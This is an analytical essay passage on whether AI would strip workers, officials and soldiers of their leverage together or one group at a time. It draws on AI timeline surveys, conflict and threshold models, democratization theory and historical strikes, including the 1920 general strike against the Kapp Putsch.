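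These cases may give too favourable a picture, because people remember the groups that held out. In September 1945 a strike by about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers stopped much of New York's business for several days. Automatic elevators had existed for decades, but passengers had distrusted them. Building owners installed them widely in the years that followed, and the operators' jobs disappeared. The strike probably sped up automation, because the technology was ready and owners could install it without the operators' help.

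Whether a substitute is ready and who controls its introduction therefore matter more than how much a strike would cost. Before the miners' strike of 1984, the British government prepared a cruder substitute, which included large stocks of coal at power stations. A group can appear to keep all its bargaining power until its employer has a substitute ready.

General-purpose AI would shorten that preparation most for people who work at computers. Replacing a programmer requires no construction, so AI developers could be among the first chokepoint workers to lose their leverage, perhaps within a few years. Air traffic controllers also work at screens, but the FAA would have to prove that software almost never made a fatal mistake, which could take decades. Dockworkers and electricians will probably keep their leverage longer than most office workers, because ports have to buy and install their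 machines and no machine can yet do an electrician's job.

This would leave labor with some leverage after clerks and programmers had lost theirs, but the workers who held it would not have to use it for anyone else. The East Coast dockworkers' contract, for example, protects only dockworkers. New Politics cites the historian Nelson Lichtenstein on the General Motors plants of 1937, where workers in strategic departments won quick gains by walking out, which sometimes led to layoffs in neighboring departments.

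## What order and spacing do forecasters expect?

Programmers could lose their leverage within a few years and dockworkers in a few decades, but such judgements cover only a few jobs. Forecasters have estimated dates for much broader events, such as machines becoming able to do every human task. These dates are an indirect guide to when a group will lose its leverage, because they mostly concern what machines will be able to do, not when employers or governments will stop needing people.

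### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combines the estimates of the 2,778 researchers who took part in the 2023 round. The combined estimates give a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They give a 10 per cent chance by 2037, and a 50 per cent chance by 2116, that machines could take over every occupation.

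An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the two forecasts surprising and say they don't know what causes it. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap of more than sixty years.

They suggest several possible causes. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and thinking about a real surgeon may make automation seem further away. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation". Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

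Misreading is quite plausible, because professional analysts have misread the question too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the instruction. Physical work looks like a weaker explanation. Asked to name a job likely to be among the last automated, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. They also expected machines to be able to wire a new house by about 2040. Many may have thought their own work was the hardest to automate.

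The question behind the 2116 date did not ask when employers will have finished replacing workers, and nobody knows how many respondents answered as if it had. The 69 years between 2047 and 2116 are therefore not necessarily the time employers would take to replace workers once machines can do their jobs.

Small changes in question format also change forecasts a great deal. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach a given level, the 50 per cent date was 17 years away, but it was 34 years away when they named the years and asked for the chance in each. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both questions.

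AI Impacts released the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the 50 per cent date moved to 2042 for every task and to 2098 for every occupation. The gap had narrowed to 56 years, still without a clear explanation. AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024, almost two years before publishing them. About 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences.

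A survey with more company staff would probably have produced earlier dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. News coverage, however, may make the survey's forecasts look too early. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which merges the task and occupation questions into one estimate, found that the task dates had been much more widely reported than the later occupation dates.

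### Panels, websites and modellers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records in many fields). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers to its latest question about human-level AI, from April and May 2026. The question was when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which the median panelist gave an 80 per cent chance, so dates without that assumption would be later.

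Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, give much earlier dates for an easier test. To count as the "first general AI system", an AI must pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a person, other cognitive tests and a robotics test. In February 2025 users expected this in mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. By late July 2026 their median forecast was October 2032. The date moved about two years later despite fast progress in software, perhaps because of the robotics test.

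The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its dates both later and earlier. In January 2026 it expected AI to write software without human help in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, in 2034, according to *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* on the Romanian site HotNews. By November Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would come "in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) links such changes of mind to a report published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They attributed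 most of the increase to help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Kokotajlo's group moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. If nobody tries to slow progress, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

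Part of this disagreement is about words. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22 per cent said human-level general AI already existed. Most of that group presumably don't believe employers could already do without their staff.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by forecasting only how well AI will do text-based tasks. Experienced workers judged AI's work on more than 6,000 such tasks from American job descriptions. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in mid-2024 and over 70 per cent by the autumn of 2025. If the trend lasts, AI will do most text-based tasks acceptably 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. The improvement was broad, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks,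 so AI may become able to do the work of clerks in firms and in ministries at about the same time. But work that is acceptable nine times in ten may not be good enough for an office that has to defend its decisions on appeal.

### Soldiers and officials

None of these forecasts includes a separate date for soldiers or officials. Read literally, "every occupation" includes infantry soldiers and benefits clerks, so both would be replaceable by the date forecast for every occupation, if not earlier. That date doesn't show the order in which workers, soldiers and officials would become replaceable.

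Senior officers have made numerical predictions about the armed forces. In November 2020 General Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, said the army of the 2030s might be 120,000 strong, including perhaps 30,000 robots, "who knows?". That would leave 90,000 people, more than the regular army had at the time, so he may have been counting reservists or imagining robots added to the existing soldiers. In 2024 Mark Milley, the retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed that a quarter to a third of the American military would be robotic within ten to fifteen years. Neither man explained how he reached his figure, and a force could meet either forecast and still depend on its people.

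The British think tank Reform estimated in 2017 that websites and chatbots could replace up to 90 per cent of Whitehall's administrators by 2030. By 2025 the civil service employed about a third more people than in 2016, partly because of Brexit and the pandemic. Reform was recommending the change as well as forecasting it, and ministers had other priorities.

The table collects the forecasts. They date different events, so the years are not directly comparable.

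| Work covered | Event | Forecaster | Median or 50% date | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | Machines can do every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| All jobs | Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
| All jobs | Machines can do every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | – |
| All jobs | Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | – |
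| Non-physical jobs | AI outperforms top professionals | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050 | If before 2100 |
| Non-physical jobs | AI outperforms top professionals | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 | If before 2100 |
| Text-based tasks | AI does most of them acceptably | MIT researchers, 2026 | 2030 | 88–97% success, if trends last |
| Mixed tests | First general AI system | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 | – |
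| Mostly AI research | Superintelligence | AI Futures Project, January 2026 | 2034 | Moved earlier in November |
| Military | A quarter to a third of US forces are robotic | Mark Milley, 2024 | 2034–2039 | Personal guess |
| Military | 30,000 robots in a British army of 120,000 | Nick Carter, 2020 | 2030s | Personal guess |
| Administration | Software replaces Whitehall administrators | Reform, 2017 | 2030 | Up to 90% of them |

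### Orders that scenario writers choose

Scenarios have to put events in some order, which the surveys leave out. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a writer who helped with the project, summarises it. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which takes them past human level in the middle of that year and to superintelligence by early 2028. The US government brings the AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors, and an arms race with China follows. Later, superintelligent AI directs rapid industrial expansion and robot building.

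In this order, programmers and AI researchers become dispensable first, other office staff soon afterwards, and manual workers and soldiers last, all within a few years. The gaps are short because the writers assume that AI will automate its own research early and that this will speed up nearly everything else. A forecaster who thought that factories and field trials set the pace could also expect programmers to become dispensable in 2027, but expect the infantry to follow twenty years later.

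The order in Forethought's reports depends heavily on the question each one addresses. Its report on AI-enabled coups is about how a leader might seize power, so it focuses mostly on robots that could replace soldiers early. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by two of the same researchers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is about how AI might expand physical production. In that report, AI first directs human manual workers, and robot factories come later. Until then, those workers would be the scarce part of the economy and have more leverage than they do now.

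### The slow view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the short gaps and the early dates. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Factories took roughly forty years after the first power stations to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, as firms turn models into products and people learn to work with them. They think the change will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI.

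On this view, private offices would change well before courts and benefit agencies, leaving a long time before AI weakened officials. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because much of it is secret, so their argument gives little guidance on soldiers.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports the slow view with recent data, comparing forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam's explanation is that test questions have clear answers and real work often does not. This difference also weakens the case for reading METR's finding as a doubling of useful research, since METR relied on well-specified tests. However, Naam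 uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR measured the faster pace, because the company has not published comparable figures.

Slow adoption would widen the remaining window only if it delayed some groups more than others, which is likely because armies take far longer to buy weapons than firms take to buy chatbots.

### Why separate medians cannot give the spacing

If a forecaster expects workers to lose their leverage in 2045, officials in 2055 and soldiers in 2075, the central estimates put thirty years between the first loss and the last. Each date is the middle of a range, so the actual gap depends on whether the three losses tend to come early or late together.

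The next table is an invented example. It assumes a 40 per cent chance that AI takes over AI research and so speeds up progress in every field, and a 60 per cent chance that it does not.

| Invented example | Chance | Workers | Officials | Soldiers | Remaining window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up | 40% | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2 years |
| It does not | 60% | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 | 30 years |

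The chance that workers have lost their leverage stays at 40 per cent until 2045, so that year is their median. The medians for officials and soldiers are 2055 and 2075 for the same reason. Anyone who saw only these medians would expect a thirty-year window and miss the 40 per cent chance that it lasts only two years.

If every group's dates and chances stayed the same but the link between them were removed, the medians wouldn't change. The soldiers' date might depend on the price of batteries, for example, and the officials' date on a court ruling. The window would then be two years only if all three groups happened to get their early dates, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent.

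Two events can also have the same median date and still be likely to happen years apart. If computing power were scarce, buying it for the economy first might delay its use in the army, or the reverse. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: workers lose their leverage in 2035 and soldiers in 2055, soldiers lose theirs in 2035 and workers in 2055, or both lose it in 2045. The median is 2045 for both groups, but there is a two-in-three chance that the losses come twenty years apart.

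The likelihood of the link depends mostly on AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked for the chance that AI progress in the next few years would squeeze six years of advances into two. Forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The estimate rose to 18 per cent, presumably among the superforecasters, in scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. If the example used 20 per cent instead of 40, the chance of a two-year window would be one in five with the link and less than one in a hundred without it. But six years in two is only a threefold acceleration, which would shorten a thirty-year gap to about ten years, not two, even if it lasted and reached every field.

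Changes in researchers' forecasts give a little evidence that the dates move together. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation 48 years earlier, and both moved earlier again in the 2024 round. But forecasts for individual tasks moved less uniformly. Of the 32 that Grace and colleagues could compare between 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of only one year.

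Faster AI research could even lengthen the window, because it would probably do more for software than for robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning and simulation. If faster research helped only software in the invented example, workers would lose their leverage in 2031, officials in 2032 and soldiers in 2075, so the window would be 44 years instead of 30. If it also helped robots, but the army took ten more years to buy and test them, soldiers would lose their leverage in 2043 and the window would be 12 years.

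## In theory, does simultaneous loss make resistance harder?

Whether a longer gap between the first loss of leverage and the last protects people better depends on how many groups have to resist together. In a hypothetical example, officials lose their leverage in 2032, workers in 2036 and soldiers in 2042. If any one group can stop an abuse alone, protection lasts until 2042, because soldiers can still refuse orders when the government no longer needs the other two groups. If it takes two groups, protection ends in 2036, when only the soldiers still have leverage. If it takes all three, protection ends in 2032.

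The table compares these dates with a simultaneous loss in 2036, which is close to the average of the three.

| Groups needed to stop an abuse | Protection ends, staggered loss | Protection ends, simultaneous loss | Effect of staggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2042 | 2036 | 6 years longer |
| Any two | 2036 | 2036 | None |
| All three | 2032 | 2036 | 4 years shorter |

The effect of staggering the losses on resistance depends on the year chosen for the simultaneous loss it is compared with. Staggering would never help if all three groups would otherwise lose their leverage in 2042, and it would never hurt if they would otherwise all lose it in 2032.

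How many groups must refuse to cooperate to stop a ruler depends largely on how many the ruler needs. To deport a million people, a government needs officials to draw up lists, police or soldiers to make arrests, and drivers to move the deportees. If any of these groups refused and could not be replaced, the deportations would stall, so staggered losses would leave some protection until the last group became replaceable. But a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election may need only enough loyal soldiers to hold the capital. Officials and workers could try to make the country ungovernable, but they would probably have to stop work together, and staggered losses would shorten the time in which they could.

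### Why a divided movement usually loses

Real conflicts also involve luck, which *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) includes in its mathematical model of a conflict over AI. A pro-human movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help people work, and an opposing movement wants to use AI to replace people, without such limits. The pro-human movement has m parts and its opponent has n. They fight a series of battles along a line of positions. The winner of each battle takes a position from the other side but may lose it in the next. The pro-human movement wins the conflict if it gets n positions ahead of where it started, and loses if it falls m behind.

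Each side divides its force equally among its parts. Force here covers money, people, public support and morale. If the opponent has s times as much force as the pro-human movement, whose total is F, then each pro-human part has F/m and each opposing part has sF/n. The odds of winning a battle are the ratio of these two amounts, or n to sm. (One sentence in the paper swaps m and n, but its equations follow this version.) Writing r for sm/n, the pro-human movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + r), and its chance of winning the whole conflict is

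q = (1 − r^m) / (1 − r^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when r is exactly 1.

Suppose the opponent is twice as strong and has two parts, so s = 2 and n = 2. A united pro-human movement (m = 1) then has r = 1, so each battle is an even contest. The movement wins the conflict if it gets two positions ahead of where it started before falling one behind. Its chance of winning the first two battles is one in four. But if it wins once and then loses, it is back where it started and can try again, which raises its overall chance to one in three.

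If the same movement splits into three parts, each part has a third of the force and wins one battle in four. The movement can survive some defeats, but it loses many more battles, and its chance of winning falls to 26/242, or 0.11, compared with 0.20 if it split into two.

A movement sometimes has a better chance of winning if it is divided. If the opponent has only half the movement's force, a united movement wins with probability 0.76 and one split in two with probability 0.80, because a movement that will win most of its battles anyway gains from being able to lose one. Park and Tegmark prove that against a sufficiently strong opponent, a fully united movement has the best chance of winning, and that this chance falls towards zero as the movement splits into more and more parts.

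The argument for unity also depends on strength deciding most battles. A more general version of the formula allows for luck by raising r to the power 1/R. The example above uses R = 1. With R = 3, luck matters more, and against the stronger opponent the united movement still has a chance of 0.33, but the movement split in three now has 0.38. The argument for unity is therefore strongest when the opponent is powerful and luck seldom decides battles. That may be true of a long campaign over a law, but it is less obviously true of a single night of protests.

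### When it pays to help another group

Park and Tegmark then ask when each member would choose unity. Uniting costs a member c, for example in wages lost during a sympathy strike, and if the movement wins, the member gains b in every later year. A member should pay if

b × V × (increase in the chance of winning) > c,

where V is what a gain of 1 in every future year is worth today. V depends on patience. For a member who values a gain about 5 per cent less for each year of delay, it is 19.5. For a very impatient member, who values it nearly 40 per cent less for each year, it is only 1.5.

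In the example with s = 2, uniting three parts raises the chance of winning by 0.23. If winning is worth 1,000 dollars a year, the patient member should be willing to pay up to 19.5 × 0.23 × 1,000, or about 4,400 dollars, and the impatient one up to about 350 dollars.

These sums assume the benefit starts the next year. A soldier whose job is safe until 2042 has less reason to help an official who will lose hers in 2032. For him, the formula should count only the years after his own group would have lost its leverage. The table shows the most each kind of member should give up.

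| Years until the member's own group is affected | Patient member | Impatient member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,400 | $350 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $130 |
| 10 | $2,700 | $2 |

Staggering the losses by ten years removes about two-fifths of the movement's support from patient members and nearly all of its support from impatient members. This is the clearest argument in the model that simultaneous loss helps resistance, since people who expect to suffer soon will sacrifice more to help each other.

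Members can also be wrong about what they would gain. Park and Tegmark call a member naive if she underestimates the harm the opponent would do to her, and complacent if she underestimates its strength. If the opponent is twice as strong as the movement but she believes it is only a tenth as strong, then by the formula she would expect a 99.7 per cent chance of winning with a movement split in three and 95 per cent with a united one, so she would see no reason to unite. Later groups are more likely to make these mistakes when losses are staggered, because they have not yet felt any harm.

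Simultaneous loss is more likely to produce defeatism, the belief that the opponent is too strong to beat. A member who thinks the opponent is twenty times as strong expects unity to raise the chance of winning from about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. Even if she is patient, she should pay only about 150 dollars for that increase. Workers who see ministries and armies buying machines at the same time as their own employers may well feel this way.

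Some members may gain if the other side wins. Park and Tegmark call them collaborationists and assume that they may be mistaken about their interests, but a soldier could be right about his. If a government saves money on officials and uses part of it to raise army pay, he could be better off for ten years, and he may have retired by the time robots can replace him. A pro-human victory would then leave him worse off, so he would oppose unity even if supporting it required no sacrifice.

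Park and Tegmark use digital artists as an example of waiting too long. In 2022 some artists thought image generators weren't good enough to threaten them, but within a year the pictures had improved so much that many feared for their income. The evidence is a few social media posts, which illustrate complacency but don't show how common it was.

The model probably makes uniting look harder in one way and easier in another. It requires every group to agree, so one impatient group can block unity for all the others, although real movements often manage without some potential members. The same requirement means that no group can benefit from unity without contributing to it. In practice, warehouse workers can let officials strike for a law that protects both, and lose no wages themselves.

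### Groups that weaken while the others decide

Park and Tegmark's largest omission regarding staggered loss is that they keep each side's force constant. The pro-human movement can be united or divided, but none of its members becomes powerless over time, which is what losing leverage to AI means. The formula can give a rough idea of the effect of that loss.

Suppose officials, workers and soldiers each supply a third of the movement's force, and the opponent starts out twice as strong as all three together. If they unite in 2031, before anyone has lost leverage, their chance of winning is 0.33. If they wait until 2033, officials have lost their force, the opponent is three times as strong as the other two groups together, and the chance falls to 0.21. By 2037 the soldiers are alone against an opponent with six times their force, and the chance is 0.08. If soldiers had supplied half of the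 original force, which may be more realistic, the chance in 2037 would be 0.14.

If all three groups instead lost their leverage in 2036, a united movement would have a 0.33 chance of success until that year and none afterwards. Its chance would be higher than under staggered loss from 2032 to 2036, and lower from 2036 to 2042. Staggered loss therefore gives people more years to resist, but a lower chance of success in most of them.

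Under either pattern, the best time to unite is before the first group loses its leverage. But that is also when the fewest people have been harmed and when impatient or complacent people are least willing to make sacrifices.

Some economic models allow power to shift. *Political Economy in a Changing World*, by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, provides a general framework for how institutions develop when political power changes unpredictably. A model of that kind would fit the gradual replacement of people better than one in which power is fixed. But it would still treat a whole group as a single decision-maker, while a strike depends on the separate decisions of thousands of people.

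### Who goes first

A clerk who strikes alone will probably lose her job, but she probably won't if 10,000 others strike with her. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) builds a theory on this difference. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 per cent waits until half the group has joined.

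Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the second to join, and the two of them are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with somebody whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe them as completely different.

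The same reasoning applies to three groups. Suppose there are 1,000 officials, 1,000 workers and 1,000 soldiers, and AI weakens the officials first. They are angry enough that all of them will protest once one does. The workers and soldiers haven't been affected and will wait until 40 per cent of the 3,000 have joined. The protest stops at 1,000 people, or 33 per cent. If the workers and soldiers had waited for only 30 per cent, everyone would have joined. If AI had weakened all three groups at once and made them equally angry, everyone would have joined once one person did.

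However, a shared grievance doesn't guarantee that anyone will start. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone badly wants to act but has a threshold of one, meaning that each person will join only after one other person has acted, so they all wait. Simultaneous loss could leave a whole country in this position, because it would make people angrier but also make it riskier to go first. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than those with it, since they are easier to dismiss. Workers whom software can replace are in a similar position.

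Resistance may start more easily in a varied group. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was small, at most about six people rioted. Once it passed about 12.2, nearly everyone did. A movement of clerks, dockers and infantry would probably have more varied thresholds than a movement of clerks alone, so it would be more likely to include the few people prepared to begin. In this respect, simultaneous loss would make resistance easier, as long as the three groups hear about each other's protests.

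People also pay more attention to their friends. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50 per cent sees that 48 of the 100 people around him have joined a riot. If he counted everyone equally, he would stay out. But 20 of them are his friends, and 15 of these have joined. If each friend counts twice, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120 people, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. Officials and soldiers who live in separate places and seldom meet would have little of this influence on each other. Friendships can also prevent a riot. In Granovetter's simulations of the crowd in which everybody would otherwise riot, the most common result after he added friendships was a single rioter, because people gave extra weight to friends who had not joined.

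Chance also affects whether a riot grows. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population in which thresholds are spread evenly, 37 per cent of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 per cent will contain exactly one person willing to start and nobody who would join a single rioter. About half of the crowds will therefore produce no rioters or only one, though all are drawn from the same population. A government could therefore infer little from one failed strike about whether the next will fail.

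Macy and Evtushenko found that this sensitivity shrinks if people are slightly unpredictable. When they let individuals occasionally join before their threshold was reached, or fail to join after it, protests often got past the gaps that had stopped them, and some began without a committed instigator. Outcomes then depended more on how strongly people cared. Unpredictability had a larger effect in larger groups, so a movement of millions of workers is less likely than a headquarters staff of 200 officers to stall because one person is missing.

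All of these models count how many people join, but a large protest doesn't always have leverage. If software could do the work of all 3,000 people in the example, their strike might do the government almost no harm. A big crowd could still frighten ministers or influence an election, but through its size and votes rather than by refusing to work.

### Exchanging temporary power for lasting rights

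A group that knows it will lose its leverage can try to use it to win something first. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains nineteenth-century voting reforms as an exchange of this kind. In its theory, a rich elite governs a poor majority, which can sometimes threaten a revolution. At other times the poor are disorganised or would lose too much from a revolution. When the threat appears, the elite can promise them money, but the poor know the payments will stop once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote is more credible, because they can keep voting to tax the rich even when they can no longer threaten a revolution.

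This example uses invented numbers that fit the theory. Each poor person has an income of 1 a year, and would have 2 a year in a democracy that taxed the rich. A revolution would destroy part of the economy and leave each with 1.5 a year permanently. Without granting the vote, the elite can raise each poor person's income to 2 in any year when the poor threaten a revolution, but it returns to 1 when the threat ends. If income next year counts for nine-tenths as much as income this year, a revolution is worth 15 in total to each poor person and democracy is worth 20.

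If the threat arises in only one year in ten, the elite's temporary payments are worth 11.9 to the poor, less than the 15 they would get from a revolution. The poor refuse the payments, and the elite has to grant the vote to avoid losing everything. If the threat arises in seven years out of ten, the payments could be worth as much as 17.3, so the poor accept them and do not get the vote. Groups that can often make trouble may therefore win fewer rights than groups that rarely can. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

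The exact conditions are less settled than the general argument. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in the *Journal of Politics*, responds to Acemoglu and Robinson's correction of their paper's main result.

Workers whom AI will soon replace are an extreme case of a rare threat, because once they lose the power to make it, they will never regain it. In the example, a temporary payment would then be worth only 11, because they would get one good year and then the old income permanently. They should therefore refuse bonuses and one-off pay rises, and hold out for something they will keep after they lose their leverage. New York's typographers did roughly this when they held out for jobs for life.

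Two of the theory's assumptions are doubtful here. One is that the elite must respond at once, because the poor will otherwise revolt and always win. A government that expects to be able to replace its officials in two years could agree to talks and prolong them until then. The other is that rights are permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that once people have the vote and political parties, it is hard to exclude them again. This is partly because the excluded people could retaliate, and AI might remove their ability to do so.

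Rights do not always last. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and fell to Louis Napoleon's coup in 1851. Soldiers have often taken rights away. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson mention many Latin American coups aimed specifically at reducing redistribution to the poor.

A right that officials win in 2031 is therefore safer if some other group still has the leverage to defend it in 2035. When losses are staggered, such a group exists, at least for a while. If every group lost its leverage at once, the only protection left would be the right itself and whatever courts and habits the government still respected.

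### Whether the others would help

Simultaneous loss could make people notice the danger sooner. When one trade declines, others can treat it as that trade's bad luck, as most of Britain did with the handloom weavers. If a clerk, her brother in the army and her neighbour at the warehouse all found in the same year that their employers had stopped bargaining, they might realise they had the same problem. A government would also find it harder to favour one group with money saved on another, since it would no longer need any of them.

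But people who keep their jobs may not notice that they have lost their leverage until a strike fails. Under staggered loss, the failure of the officials' strike in 2033 would warn workers and soldiers while they could still act. If the loss were simultaneous, all three groups might learn only at the same time that they had lost their leverage.

Staggered loss would also let voters respond. If the losses were spread over ten years, two or three elections would probably fall between them, and voters could judge by what had already happened instead of by a forecast.

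It is doubtful that the later groups would use that time. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects AI to affect office workers, cities and younger people first, and thinks that American politicians whose voters live elsewhere could dismiss the losses as "other people's jobs". Some of those voters might enjoy seeing well-paid professionals in trouble. Leicht isn't sure how much this matters, because fear of losing a job usually influences politics more than actual job losses do, and fear can spread to people whose own work is safe. If it did spread, some later groups would help the groups affected first, out of self-interest, long before AI could replace them.

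A government can also influence the order in which groups lose their power. It could automate the most disliked offices first, promise soldiers that their jobs are safe, and wait until the officials have gone before it confronts the unions. Park and Tegmark's opponent cannot do this, because it always faces the same total force. Staggered losses are more dangerous when the government sets the order than when technology determines it, because the government would leave until last the group least likely to help the others.

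On balance, simultaneous loss probably makes resistance harder. Its main advantage for resistance is that all three groups could act together at full strength beforehand, but people who are impatient, complacent or waiting for somebody else to start are unlikely to do so. Staggered loss has a more practical advantage, because later groups can act after seeing what happened to the first. That advantage may be small if only one group is left and it has no sympathy for the others.

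The order in which workers, soldiers and officials lose leverage may matter as much as how far apart the losses are. Infantry will probably be harder to replace than clerks, so soldiers would most likely be the last group with leverage. They could refuse to fire on a crowd, but they could also follow orders, as the troops who put down the threshing riots did, or take power themselves. If workers were last, they could stop the economy but would face a government whose robots did not refuse orders. Workers would also far outnumber soldiers, and many more families would include one.

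## What happened when these groups resisted together or alone?

In three twentieth-century conflicts, the outcome depended heavily on which groups took part. In Germany in 1920, workers and officials defeated a military coup within five days. In Poland in 1981, a union with more than nine million members faced soldiers and police who obeyed orders, and it took more than seven years to prevail. In Britain in 1984, the miners went on strike largely alone and lost within a year.

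### Germany, March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. Early in 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the largest Freikorps to disband. The Freikorps were volunteer units, mostly of former soldiers, that the government had used against left-wing uprisings. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused the order. On the night of 12 March he sent one of the units, the 5,000-strong Ehrhardt Brigade, to seize the capital and make Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, chancellor.

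Noske asked his generals to defend the government. Arnold Brecht, a senior official in the Chancellery, recalls in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966) that all but one advised against it, and that General Hans von Seeckt gave as the reason, "The German army does not shoot at the German army". President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. As they left, their press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike to pass on to the newspapers.

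Brecht then collected the Chancellery's official stamps and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how unconvincing the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without them. When one of Kapp's men asked him to work for the new chancellor, he replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and he left with the stamps. Brecht published this story 46 years later and it presents him favorably, but historians agree that most senior officials in Berlin refused to cooperate.

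Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, traces how the strike spread. The main union federation and the federation of office workers joined on Saturday 13 March, the day of the coup. The Communists at first refused to rescue a government they despised, but joined on the 14th, followed by the Christian unions on the 15th and the civil servants' federation on the 16th. Many of their members had already stopped work. By Monday about 12 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, were on strike. Trains, trams, post and telephone services stopped, and no newspapers appeared. Berlin lost its electricity, gas and water, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. The central bank, the Reichsbank, refused to pay the rebel soldiers.

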